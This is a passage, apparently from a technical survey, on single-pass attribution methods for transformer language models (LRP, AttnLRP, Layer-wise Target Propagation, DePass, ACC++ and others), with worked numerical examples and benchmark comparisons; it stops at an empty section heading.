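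One argument for equal splitting is symmetry. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs are switched on, gives an equal split when the baseline is zero. A different baseline can make the split unequal. If a rises from 1 to 2 and b rises from 1 to 3, their product rises from 1 to 6, and the same averaging assigns 2 to a and 3 to b.

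Equal splitting also depends on how the computation is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, halving the credit at each multiplication assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6, even though the function, output and gradients are the same.

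To see whether this matters in a trained model, You et al. built two small attention networks without softmax to classify handwritten digits. The networks shared their weights and computed the same function, differing only in the order of two matrix multiplications. Their AttnLRP scores correlated at 0.79, whereas a method that depended only on the function would have given 1. Integrated Gradients gave 1, but its scores correlated at −0.37 with the effects of removing pixels, so passing this test does not guarantee useful scores.

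The argument for freezing one factor is that the two often play different roles. Freezing the gate is reasonable when tracing where a gated neuron's content came from. But if the neuron matters because its gate opens on some prompts and not on others, freezing the gate assigns no credit to whatever opened it.

A gated neuron in Llama is a product of three factors, because its SiLU gate multiplies the gate's input by the sigmoid of that input. If the gate's input is 2 and the up-projection is 3, the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Input times gradient gives 6.54 to the gate and 5.28 to the up-projection, which together are more than twice the activation. Freezing the sigmoid and splitting the remaining product equally gives 2.64 to each. Freezing the whole gate, as Golden's detached Jacobian does, gives 0 to the gate and 5.28 to the up-projection. Jantsch and colleagues make the split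 adjustable, using weights for the two paths that sum to one.

### Attention

An attention head multiplies weights by values, so it raises the same question about products. The weights also come from a softmax, which has no natural zero.

Suppose an attention head reads two positions. Its attention scores, the scaled dot products of query and key, are 1.10 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are single numbers, 4 and 0, the head's output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

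Input times gradient assigns 3 to the values and 0.82 each to the query and the keys for their part in the first score. These attributions add up to 4.65, while the output is 3. Ali and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption, that the excess is proportional to the covariance between scores and values. In this example it is exactly twice that covariance. They expect some covariance in practice because a token's score and value both depend on the same vector.

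They fix this by freezing the attention weights, so the values get all 3 units and the queries and keys get none. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a newer method for image transformers that also freezes them. The credits add up exactly, but the rule gives no credit for effects that pass through queries, such as those of the S-inhibition heads.

AttnLRP instead splits the product equally, with 1.5 for the values and 1.5 for the weights, and passes the second half back through softmax with a Taylor expansion at the actual scores. For score s_i with weight p_i, the rule is

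R(s_i) = s_i × (R(p_i) − p_i × Σ_j R(p_j))

For the first score this gives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41, which the equal-split rule divides between query and key. The second score gets 0. The total is 1.91 out of 3, and the remaining 1.09 goes to the constant term of the expansion.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss by noting that softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero. In the example, equal weights would produce an output of 2 without any selection. Achtibat and colleagues count the credit in the constant term as conserved, since LRP has always treated biases as extra inputs. Jantsch and colleagues, who use the same expansion, acknowledge that it breaks completeness and accept this in exchange for a more robust gradient. Either way, the sum of the token or component scores leaves out some of the output.

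Forcing the sum to come out right can make the relevances extremely large. Some earlier versions of LRP shared the constant term equally among the scores. In the example, this would assign 0.54 to the second score, which is zero, and the next step back divides by that score. On a passage about Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found relevances between about −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵ in LLaMA 2-7B with such rules, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and for frozen attention.

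The softmax rule also implicitly measures scores from a baseline of zero, even though softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but the rule then gives 0.79 to the first score and −0.38 to the second, instead of 0.41 and 0. The total is the same, but the second position now appears to have reduced the output.

### Which treatment works better?

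The evidence on these assumptions is mixed. Achtibat and colleagues scored explanations by replacing token embeddings with zeros, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B, the gap was 7.85 with attention weights and gates frozen, 9.49 with their new attention rules, and 10.93 when they also used equal splitting at the gates. Plain input times gradient scored 0.18.

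You et al. used a different model, BERT, and a different test, the correlation between each token's attribution and the effect of masking that token alone. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The advantage of freezing came mostly from the middle and later layers.

In the verb-agreement test, the ranking depended on the model family. These are the shares of sentences in which Arras and colleagues found the subject among the two highest-scoring tokens:

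| Model | Input times gradient | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 29% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 small | 26% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 69% | 88% |

They could not explain the difference. Gates can't be the whole reason, since AttnLRP still did better on BERT, which has none. The test also assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject, as a person would.

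These results show that either set of rules is clearly better than plain input times gradient, but they show little more than that. In image transformers, the rule for linear layers can matter more than the treatment of attention. In one such model, Achtibat and colleagues raised the score of the frozen-attention method from 2.53 to 6.06 by switching to the γ-rule in linear and convolutional layers. AttnLRP, with the same γ-rule, scored 6.19.

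For a language model, it seems sensible to choose whether to freeze attention based on the question being asked. Freezing it is adequate for tracing which content reached the output, but can't explain why a head attended to one position rather than another, because it sets all attribution through the attention weights to zero.

### The rules as code

All of this can be done with an ordinary backward pass. Deep-learning libraries have an operation that passes a number forward unchanged but blocks its gradient (detach in PyTorch). An analyst rewrites a few formulas with that operation, runs the backward pass, and multiplies the activations by the resulting gradients. Arras and colleagues prove for each rule that this gives the same scores as applying LRP explicitly. For AttnLRP, this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

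In the table, square brackets mark what the backward pass treats as a constant.

| Operation | Rewritten formula | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / [divisor] | To the inputs, with the total unchanged |
| Activation (SiLU) | x · [sigmoid(x)] | To the single input |
| Linear layer | no change | In proportion to each input's contribution |
| Attention, frozen | Σ_i [p_i] · v_i | To the values only |
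| Attention, AttnLRP | ½ · Σ_i p_i·v_i + [½ · Σ_i p_i·v_i], with softmax unchanged | Half to the values, part of the rest to queries and keys |
| Gate, frozen | [gate] · up | To the up-projection only |
| Gate, split equally | ½ · gate · up + [½ · gate · up] | Half to each |

RMSNorm works the same way but doesn't subtract the mean, and GELU has its own factor in place of the sigmoid. An analyst can also combine rows from different methods. For example, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) freezes attention but splits gates equally, and uses the result in relevance patching, which estimates the effects of patches.

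Biases in linear layers also absorb some credit. Arras and colleagues point out that the token scores sum exactly to the logit only if every bias is zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to test the code. Even with zero biases, AttnLRP's scores would not sum exactly to the logit, because of the softmax term.

### What a score assumes

Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They ask researchers to report their assumptions along with the scores. Attribution from one forward and one backward pass through a transformer has four assumptions to report.

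- What stays fixed. This nearly always includes the normalisation divisors and the factors inside activation functions, and often the attention weights and gates. A component that acts only through something fixed gets a score of zero, however large its effect.
- The baseline. For values, activations and products it is zero, even if the model rarely or never produces a zero there. For attention scores, zero means equal attention to every position.
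- How a product's credit is divided. The whole amount can go to the content path, or half to each factor, or some other proportion. If the split is equal, the order of multiplication matters as well.
- The output number. This can be a single logit or a difference between two, such as "are" minus "is". Probabilities cause a problem, because softmax flattens out when the model is confident. For a token with a probability close to 1, the softmax rule gives that token's logit almost no credit, and Achtibat and colleagues therefore start from the logit.

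## How is credit traced through a whole language model without a second input?

The rules for normalisation, gates and attention each cover one operation. An analyst has to chain these rules from the answer back to the first layer to score every token, head and neuron in a model. Jantsch and colleagues do this for gated transformers such as Llama with a method called Layer-wise Target Propagation. They released it in March 2026 as *Dual Path Attribution*, the name the ICML conference still uses in its listing.

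### Carrying the target backward

Suppose a component writes the vector C into the residual stream, and the rest of the network, once frozen, acts on C as a matrix M. The component's credit is then the dot product of MC with t, the unembedding vector of the token to be explained. Computing MC separately for each component would take a pass per component. But

(M C) · t = C · (Mᵀ t)

so the analyst can compute Mᵀt once and use it for every component that writes at the same point.

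Jantsch and colleagues call Mᵀt the effective target. It uses the transpose of M, although they write it as f⁻¹(t), the notation for an inverse. If a layer doubles its input, the transpose correctly doubles the target, while an inverse would halve it. A single neuron's map has no inverse, because it turns every input into a multiple of one vector. An ordinary backward pass through a linear network also multiplies by the transpose, and the paper's appendix derives each of its formulas as a gradient.

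The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the normalised inputs, attention weights and gate values.
2. At the last position, set the target to the unembedding vector of the chosen token. At all other positions it starts at zero.
3. Go from the last layer to the first. In each layer, add to the target what the MLP passes back, and then add what the attention heads pass back. The target itself carries over unchanged, because the residual stream copies its contents forward.
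4. Take the dot product of each component's output with the target at the point where the component wrote it. For an input token, use its embedding and the target below the first layer.

A positive score means the component raised the token's logit under these rules. An early head's score includes the effect of its output through later layers, so the same credit also appears in those layers' scores. Adding up the scores of all heads and neurons would therefore count this shared credit several times.

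### The five paths

Write x for the normalised stream at a neuron's position, s = x · w_gate for the gate's input, a = SiLU(s) for the gate's value, v = x · w_up for the up-projection, and λ = w_down · t for the neuron's push on the target. The neuron contributes a·v·λ to the logit. It can pass the target back along two paths:

up path = a · λ · w_up
gate path = (a/s) · v · λ · w_gate

The method adds these with weights μ_up and μ_gate, which sum to one. It also multiplies each by the normalisation's learned weights and divides by the frozen divisor. The ratio a/s is SiLU's sigmoid factor, which the method freezes. The gate formula in the paper's main text omits v, but the appendix includes it, and the credit doesn't add up without it. The dot product of x with either path is a·v·λ, the neuron's whole contribution, so weights that sum to one count that contribution once.

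For example, take a stream of two numbers, (2, 3), with no normalisation. A neuron reads its gate from the first number and its up-projection from the second, and adds its output to the first. Its output is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, so the final state is (7.28, 3). If the target is (1, 0), the logit is 7.28. With equal weights, the effective target below the neuron is

(1, 0) + ½ · 1.76 · (0, 1) + ½ · 0.88 · 3 · (1, 0) = (2.32, 0.88)

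The first number scores 2 × 2.32 = 4.64 and the second scores 3 × 0.88 = 2.64, which add up to 7.28. Setting the first number to zero would lower the logit by 7.28, and setting the second to zero would lower it by 5.28. These drops are larger than the scores because each includes the neuron's whole output, which the scores divide between the two numbers.

An attention head has three paths. Let p_ij be the weight that position i gives to position j, v_j the value at j, and o_i the weighted sum of values that the head computes at i. Let q_i and k_j be the query and key, d the head's dimension, and u_i the target at i after the head's output matrix has carried it back. Then

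value path, to position j = W_V · Σ_i p_ij · u_i
query path, to position i = W_Q · Σ_j δ_ij · k_j / √d
key path, to position j = W_K · Σ_i δ_ij · q_i / √d

where δ_ij = p_ij · (v_j − o_i) · u_i. This number is positive when the value at j supports the target more than the head's current mixture does, so that more attention to j would raise the logit. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and the backward pass undoes the rotation. The value and key paths are what spread the target from the last position to earlier ones.

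Again the three weights sum to one. By default, the value path gets ½ and the query and key paths get ¼ each, while the up and gate paths get ½ each. With these defaults, the formulas reduce to AttnLRP's rules, which divide credit in linear layers in proportion to contribution. They also leak credit at the softmax, as AttnLRP does. In the earlier example of a head with an output of 3, the three paths return 1.91 in total. The method's new elements are the adjustable weights and the use of the target to score internal components. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP among their baselines, so their results don't measure how much the method improves on it.

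### Scores for tokens

To test the token scores, the team ranked the tokens of each prompt and removed them in that order, measuring the probability of the right answer as a percentage of its original value. They then did the reverse, restoring the highest-ranked tokens first. The total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

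| Ranking of tokens | Short facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input times gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

On SQuAD, the dataset of reading-comprehension questions, the new method barely beats the average attention weight, which requires no backward pass. Its lead is much larger on film reviews, where the model has to say whether each one is positive. An attention weight shows how strongly the model attended to a word but not whether the word counted for or against the answer. Even so, with Llama-2-7B, the average attention weight beat the new method on the same reviews, 31.9 to 26.3.

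The method's speed advantage is clearer. On SQuAD, it ran about 40 times as fast as activation patching with Llama-3.1-8B and about 60 times as fast with Qwen3-4B. It used slightly more memory because it keeps the activations of the whole forward pass.

### Scores for heads and neurons

The component test works in the same way, except that it ranks all attention heads and MLP neurons and switches them off or back on. On short facts, the method had the highest total in five of the six models tested. The results for indirect object identification were less consistent:

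| Model | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Attribution patching | Heads ranked by activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 84.4 | 92.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 127.2 | 76.3 | 90.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 172.2 | 104.5 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 126.9 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 112.3 | 142.0 | 75.3 |

In two of the models, ranking heads by activation size did better, even though that ranking ignores which token the model is supposed to predict.

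Totals can exceed 100 because a model with only its most helpful parts switched on can give the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose to more than 140% of its original value after the team restored very few components, then fell as they restored parts that work against the answer. A high total therefore shows that a ranking separates helpful parts from harmful ones, but not that the top-ranked parts reproduce what the full model does. Switching parts off also puts the model in states it may never reach on ordinary text.

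Jantsch and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak result on indirect object identification in Llama-3.1-8B. The first is approximation error, because the method treats each path separately and drops effects that depend on two paths changing together. The second is that the method explains a single logit. A head that lowers the logit of "John" makes "Mary" more probable without changing the logit of "Mary", so it gets no credit. Since everything passed back is proportional to the target, an analyst could instead start from the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John". That would credit heads that suppress "John", but not heads that suppress other words.

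### The choice of weights

The default weights give the content and selection paths equal importance. To test this choice, the team varied the weight on the content path (values and up-projections) and gave the rest to queries, keys and gates:

| Weight on the content path | Tokens, film reviews | Components, indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 84.1 |
| 0.2 | 24.8 | 113.0 |
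| 0.5 | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 30.0 |

(The film-review total for equal weights is higher here than in the main comparison, so these totals are best compared only with each other.)

Token scores were best when the content and selection paths had nearly equal weights, and component scores were best when the selection path had most of the weight. Another sweep in the paper gave similar results, with the best content weight between 0.5 and 0.7 for tokens and around 0.2 for components. In the last row, the method freezes attention weights and gates completely, as Golden's linear map does, and loses about two thirds of its component score. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small act through queries.

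The largest gain came from changing only the MLP weights. Weighting the gate path 0.9 and the up path 0.1 raised the total for indirect object identification from 87.7 to 153.4, compared with 92.9 for ranking heads by size. The choice of weights can therefore matter more than the choice of method. But someone with a single prompt and no interventions can't tell which weights suit it, because the only evidence for any setting comes from ablation tests like these. Jantsch and colleagues keep equal weights as the default and leave task-specific weights for future work.

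### Other routes through the network

Other methods also work without a matched second prompt, but they differ in what they freeze and what they return. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pushes pieces of the residual stream forward instead of carrying a target back. Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita) builds a graph of the strongest connections. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part.

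| Method | What it freezes | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Normalisation divisors, sigmoid factors, and the other factors on each path | Signed scores of all components for one token's logit | One forward and one backward pass |
| DePass | Divisors, attention weights, neuron activations | A vector for each chosen part, at every later layer | A forward pass that grows with the number of parts |
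| Information Flow Routes | Divisors, attention weights | An unsigned graph for one prediction | One forward pass |
| Contextual decomposition | Not the attention weights, which it splits | The relevant part of any later activation | One propagation per source head and round, plus ablations |

**DePass** writes the residual stream as a sum of parts, for example one for each input token, and passes each part through the network separately. Normalisation divides every part by the divisor from the original run, and attention moves every part with the original attention weights. At each MLP neuron, the method divides the neuron's original output among the parts. After the last layer, the dot product of each part with the unembedding vector gives that part's contribution to the logit, and the contributions sum exactly to the logit.

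The method divides credit among a neuron's inputs in an unusual way. It takes the dot product of each part with the neuron's input vector and applies softmax to get the shares, so a part with a dot product of zero still gets a share. Suppose one of ten parts has a dot product of 2 and the other nine have 0. The first part supplied the neuron's whole input, but softmax gives it only 45% of the output and divides the other 55% among parts that supplied nothing. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic but defend it with results. When they removed the top-ranked 10% of tokens from short factual prompts, the probability of the right answer fell by 80.8% under the softmax rule and by 59.4% under a proportional one.

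The shares also depend on how the analyst divides the input. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. If the analyst treats the name as one part, it scores 6.38, every other word gains a little, and the total barely changes. This happens because the map that each part goes through depends on the other parts, which is also why the method can't be turned into a single backward pass.

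DePass keeps whole vectors instead of single scores, so an analyst can trace any direction in the residual stream, at any layer, to the tokens that produced it. Hong and colleagues used this to find misleading text. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that measures a direction in the stream, to recognise untruthful content. Llama-2-7B answered 57.5% of factual questions correctly, but only 10.2% when a false statement came first. Removing the tokens at which the probe detected untruthfulness raised accuracy to 25.7%. Removing the same number of tokens that DePass identified as the source of the signal raised it to 43.1%. However, on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, removing the tokens flagged by the probe worked better in both Qwen2 models.

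The time and memory DePass needs depend on the number of parts, because each part is a full-sized vector at every position. For the 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7B, Hong and colleagues report 7 seconds, compared with 321 for ablating them one at a time. But when Jantsch and colleagues timed DePass on SQuAD, it took 5,452 seconds, slightly longer than activation patching, because the parts did not fit in memory together. In their tests, it gave the best token ranking for short facts in Qwen3-4B, but scored −15.8 on film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than random. DePass can't credit anything that works through queries or keys, because it freezes attention weights. Hong and colleagues say that extending the method to queries and keys would make the number of terms grow quadratically.

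**Information Flow Routes** needs no unembedding vector. It starts from the final state of the stream at the last position and works out which incoming vectors make up that state. If y is the sum of the vectors z_1, z_2 and so on, the importance of z_j is proportional to

max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The closer z_j is to the sum, the more important it is. The algorithm keeps the connections above a threshold, moves to the states they came from, and repeats. It splits each head's output by source token, with attention weights held constant, but treats each MLP as one block.

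These scores are never negative. If y is (4, 0), the sum of (5, 0) and (−1, 0), the second vector gets zero, the same as a vector that contributed nothing. A vector pointing the same way as the sum also gets zero if it is at least twice as long, which can happen when other components cancel most of it. Because the calculation uses no output token, the graph shows which components formed the final state, not which ones favoured "Mary" over "John". This probably explains why the method scored close to random, and sometimes below it, when Jantsch and colleagues used it to rank tokens by their support for a particular answer, a task it wasn't designed for.

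Ferrando and Voita use it to compare the routes for different kinds of text. On indirect object identification, the routes in GPT-2 small included most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several heads that were active on every sentence. Subtracting the routes for sentences with three different names removed those general heads.

Ferrando and Voita also reexamined a task in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The researchers who first found the circuit for this task had used patches from sentences where the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita report that the same heads are just as important in those sentences, because the model still needs a number above 01. The heads became less important only when the year ended in 00. This supports their claim that patching results depend on the template, though they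 also needed a second template to show which heads were specific to the task.

**Contextual decomposition** is an older method for recurrent networks that Hsu and colleagues adapted to transformers. For a given attention head, the relevant part of its output is the difference from its average over some set of texts, and the irrelevant part is the average itself. The method therefore needs other texts, though not a matched pair, and it is explicit about its baseline. It carries both parts forward through every later operation. In attention it uses

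relevant score = (relevant query · relevant key) / √d
relevant weights = softmax(relevant scores)
relevant output = relevant weights × relevant values

and counts everything else as irrelevant.

Unlike DePass, this method does not freeze the attention weights, but it credits the selection path only in part. For example, an S-inhibition head at the end of the sentence changes the query of a name mover head. The key for "Mary" comes from an earlier position that the S-inhibition head can't influence, so that key has no relevant part. The product of a relevant query and an irrelevant key counts as irrelevant, so the formulas leave out the main way the S-inhibition head acts. The method may still give the head a high score for what it sends through the values.

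Hsu and colleagues build a circuit by starting from the output, finding the heads most relevant to it, then finding heads relevant to those, and so on. They measure relevance between two internal components by dividing the size of the relevant part by the size of the irrelevant part. This unsigned ratio helped them find the negative name mover heads, which other methods tend to miss. After each round, they remove heads one at a time and keep the removals that improve the circuit's performance, so the full procedure uses interventions.

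On three standard tasks, the rankings separated heads in the manually found circuits from other heads with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. The search took seconds, while one based on patching took hours. When heads were added in order of importance, these rankings needed fewer heads to reach the full model's performance than rankings from a gradient approximation of patching. The manual circuits performed better than either at the same size. The circuits found by the search contain only attention heads, and an analyst has to choose how many heads to add in each round.

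### Many paraphrases instead of one contrast

Spectral Circuit Analysis, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Patching*, needs no contrasting prompt, but it can't explain a single run. For each task, it takes 100 examples, each in five paraphrases, and computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, not its activations, for all 500 prompts. The loss usually compares a right answer with a wrong one, so there is still a contrast between outputs.

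The method averages the gradients over the five paraphrases, which should cancel whatever depends on the wording. It then applies singular value decomposition to all the attention heads in a layer together, or to all the MLP weights in a layer, to find the few directions that account for most of the variation, and keeps enough of them to cover 95%. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer point consistently in one direction across examples and if the head has a large share of the main directions, relative to its number of weights.

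Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M by patching in activations from contrasting prompts, so the test used a second input even though the method doesn't need one. On GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as attribution patching methods that used such prompts to compute their rankings. For indirect object identification, its top ten heads were all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, a result matched by the best attribution patching method. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, which suggests that the decomposition improves the rankings.

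Paraphrases are easier to write than matched pairs, but they don't always cancel the noise. In a task about the colours of objects, gradients varied 81% as much between paraphrases of one example as between different examples, compared with 13% in one of the verb-agreement tasks. The method also represents each attention head only by its value and output matrices, ignoring the query and key weights that determine where the head attends.

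## Can one pass explain why an attention head looked where it did?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". If the backward pass freezes the attention weights, most of the credit goes directly to the earlier "Sally", because attention heads copied the name from there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this explanation isn't useful, because it leaves out why those heads attended to "Sally" rather than some other word.

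AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation pass some credit to queries and keys, but a setting determines how much. Several newer methods instead trace a single attention decision back to the earlier components that produced it.

### A score is a sum over pairs

Before softmax, the attention score from position i to position j is

score(i → j) = x_iᵀ Ω x_j / √d

Here x_i and x_j are the normalised streams at the two positions, Ω is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and d is the head's dimension. Each stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote there. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

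score(i → j) = Σ_a Σ_b (a_i)ᵀ Ω b_j / √d

where a_i is what component a wrote at position i, and b_j is what component b wrote at position j. The sum is exact as long as the normalisation divisors keep their recorded values. Biases add a few more terms, and rotary position encodings change the matrix between the two vectors but not the form of the sum.

Suppose a simplified name mover head attends from the end of the sentence about Mary and John. Each query and key has two numbers, the first for names and the second for repetition, and the attention score is the dot product of query and key. The query is the sum of (2, 1) from an MLP and (0, −4) from an S-inhibition head. Each key is the sum of contributions from the embedding, which adds (1, 0) if the word is a name and nothing otherwise, and a duplicate token head, which adds (0, 1) at the second "John" and nothing elsewhere.

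| Pair | "Mary" | "store" | Second "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and embedding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLP and duplicate token head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition head and embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S-inhibition head and duplicate token head | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Score | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Attention weight | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

An attention score depends on both a query and a key. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weight matrices into small parts, describes a part of one query matrix that responds strongly to verbs such as "is". That response affects attention only if an earlier position has a matching key.

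### Why the other positions matter

Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, the score for "Mary" can't explain the choice of "Mary" by itself. In the example, all of that score comes from the MLP and the embedding, but the same pair gives the second "John" a 2 as well. The S-inhibition head adds nothing to the score for "Mary", yet it decides between the two names. Removing each part of the query in turn shows this:

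| Query | "Mary" | "store" | Second "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Without the MLP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Without the S-inhibition head | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

The MLP makes the head prefer names to other words, and the S-inhibition head makes it avoid the repeated name.

We can compute these weights without running the network again, because they depend only on the head's own formula, and the forward pass has already stored all of that formula's inputs. One pass is therefore enough to calculate exactly how this head's attention would change if its query lacked this vector and everything else stayed the same.

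### From sparse decomposition to ACC++

Real heads have far more pairs. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has more than 100 earlier components on each side, which makes over 10,000 pairs, and most of them contribute at least a little. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reduce this number with a singular value decomposition of Ω:

score(i → j) = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j) / √d

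Each term has one direction u_k on the query side, one direction v_k on the key side, and a fixed strength σ_k. GPT-2 small has 64 terms per head. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. If the terms are 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four are noise and the first two are signal. In practice the signal had 20 terms or fewer, often just two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one term, while a duplicate token head used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

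They then looked for the earlier heads that wrote most strongly in the signal directions, and repeated the search from those heads. The search started from three name movers and used 256 prompts. The most frequent connections included 69% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but about half of the heads found were not in that circuit. Removing a signal usually weakened the model's preference for the right name, and amplifying it strengthened that preference.

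This early version used the raw score, so it missed the competition between positions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents ACC, a method meant to find the signals that cause a head's attention. As Franco and Crovella explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, ACC replaces softmax with the score at the chosen position minus the average score elsewhere. In the example, this gives the S-inhibition head 2 and the MLP 0.5. But a plain average weights every competitor equally, whereas softmax barely responds to positions that already have very low scores.

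The current version, ACC++, uses the real softmax. Franco and colleagues apply it to one head and one pair of positions at a time, as follows:

1. Split what each earlier component wrote into its parts along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the scores.
2. Rank the candidates by their Integrated Gradients scores for the attention weight.
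3. Remove the candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

The method does this separately for the query side and the key side. On the key side, it removes a candidate from all source positions at once, since they compete with each other. For a candidate that adds c_m to the score of each position m, the ranking score is

IG = ∫₀¹ p_j(t) × (c_j − Σ_m c_m·p_m(t)) dt

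where p(t) are the attention weights after multiplying all scores by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at the chosen position with what it adds on average, so a candidate that raises all scores equally gets zero.

If we treat the two numbers in the example as the head's singular directions, there are three candidates on the query side: the S-inhibition head, which scores 0.33, the MLP's first number, which scores 0.26, and its second, which scores −0.08. These three values add up to 0.51, the difference between the actual weight of 0.84 on "Mary" and the 0.33 it would get if all attention scores were zero. ACC++ removes the S-inhibition signal first, and the weight falls to 0.26.

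The threshold is k divided by the number of positions the head can attend to. With k = 2.5, the value Franco and colleagues use for indirect object identification, the threshold here is 0.83, so the search stops. The trace leaves out the MLP, even though removing the MLP's first number alone would have lowered the weight to 0.49. ACC++ therefore finds a set of signals whose removal is enough to break the attention, but it may miss other signals the attention depends on.

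Franco and colleagues chose k from a bend in the distribution of attention weights, which lay between 1.5 and 2.5 in their models. Lower values of k give larger circuits, and the researchers have no general rule for setting it. To trace a whole circuit, they start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and apply the procedure to each attention head they reach. The trace ends at MLPs, because the method doesn't explain what caused an MLP to write a signal.

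### Different circuits for the same task

ACC++ gives much smaller circuits than ACC. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, its circuits averaged 215 connections, down from 7,086. Across the tasks and models tested, most signals used a single direction. This makes it practical to compare prompts one by one. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 prompts in 15 wordings, half with the indirect object named first and half with it named second.

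In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that also appears on, for example, the "2" in "arr1, arr2" in computer code. A language model labelled this signal "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes the matching signal at the final "to", and a name mover then attends to "Kelly". This can't work when the indirect object comes first, and the same name mover then relies on more general signals about repeated structure, a difference that a list of heads alone wouldn't show.

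In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. One head became active on the second "to" in sentences about "commuting to the station". Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

The team also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits used mostly the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals between those components differed. The more distantly related two languages were, the more their circuits differed, with a correlation of 0.88 across only six pairs of languages.

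The labels are less certain than the circuits. One language model wrote them, and another tested whether each label distinguished its signal's strongest examples from random text. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues compared the circuits with published ones for three tasks and found about as much overlap as ACC and patching-based methods achieve. This is weak evidence for ACC++, because the published circuits are meant to cover many prompts at once, and the main finding from ACC++ is that circuits differ between prompts. They also removed or amplified the signals while the model performed indirect object identification. These changes barely altered the residual stream but affected the model's performance much more than the same changes to random signals. This second test is more convincing because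 it measures the model's answers, not only the attention weights that ACC++ was designed to explain.

The method also relies on singular directions being a good way to divide the stream, since any other complete set of directions would give an equally exact sum. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* offers some support for this choice. It shows that singular vectors match features in a model whose features can be observed, and proves that a match is expected under a range of conditions.

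### UNPACK

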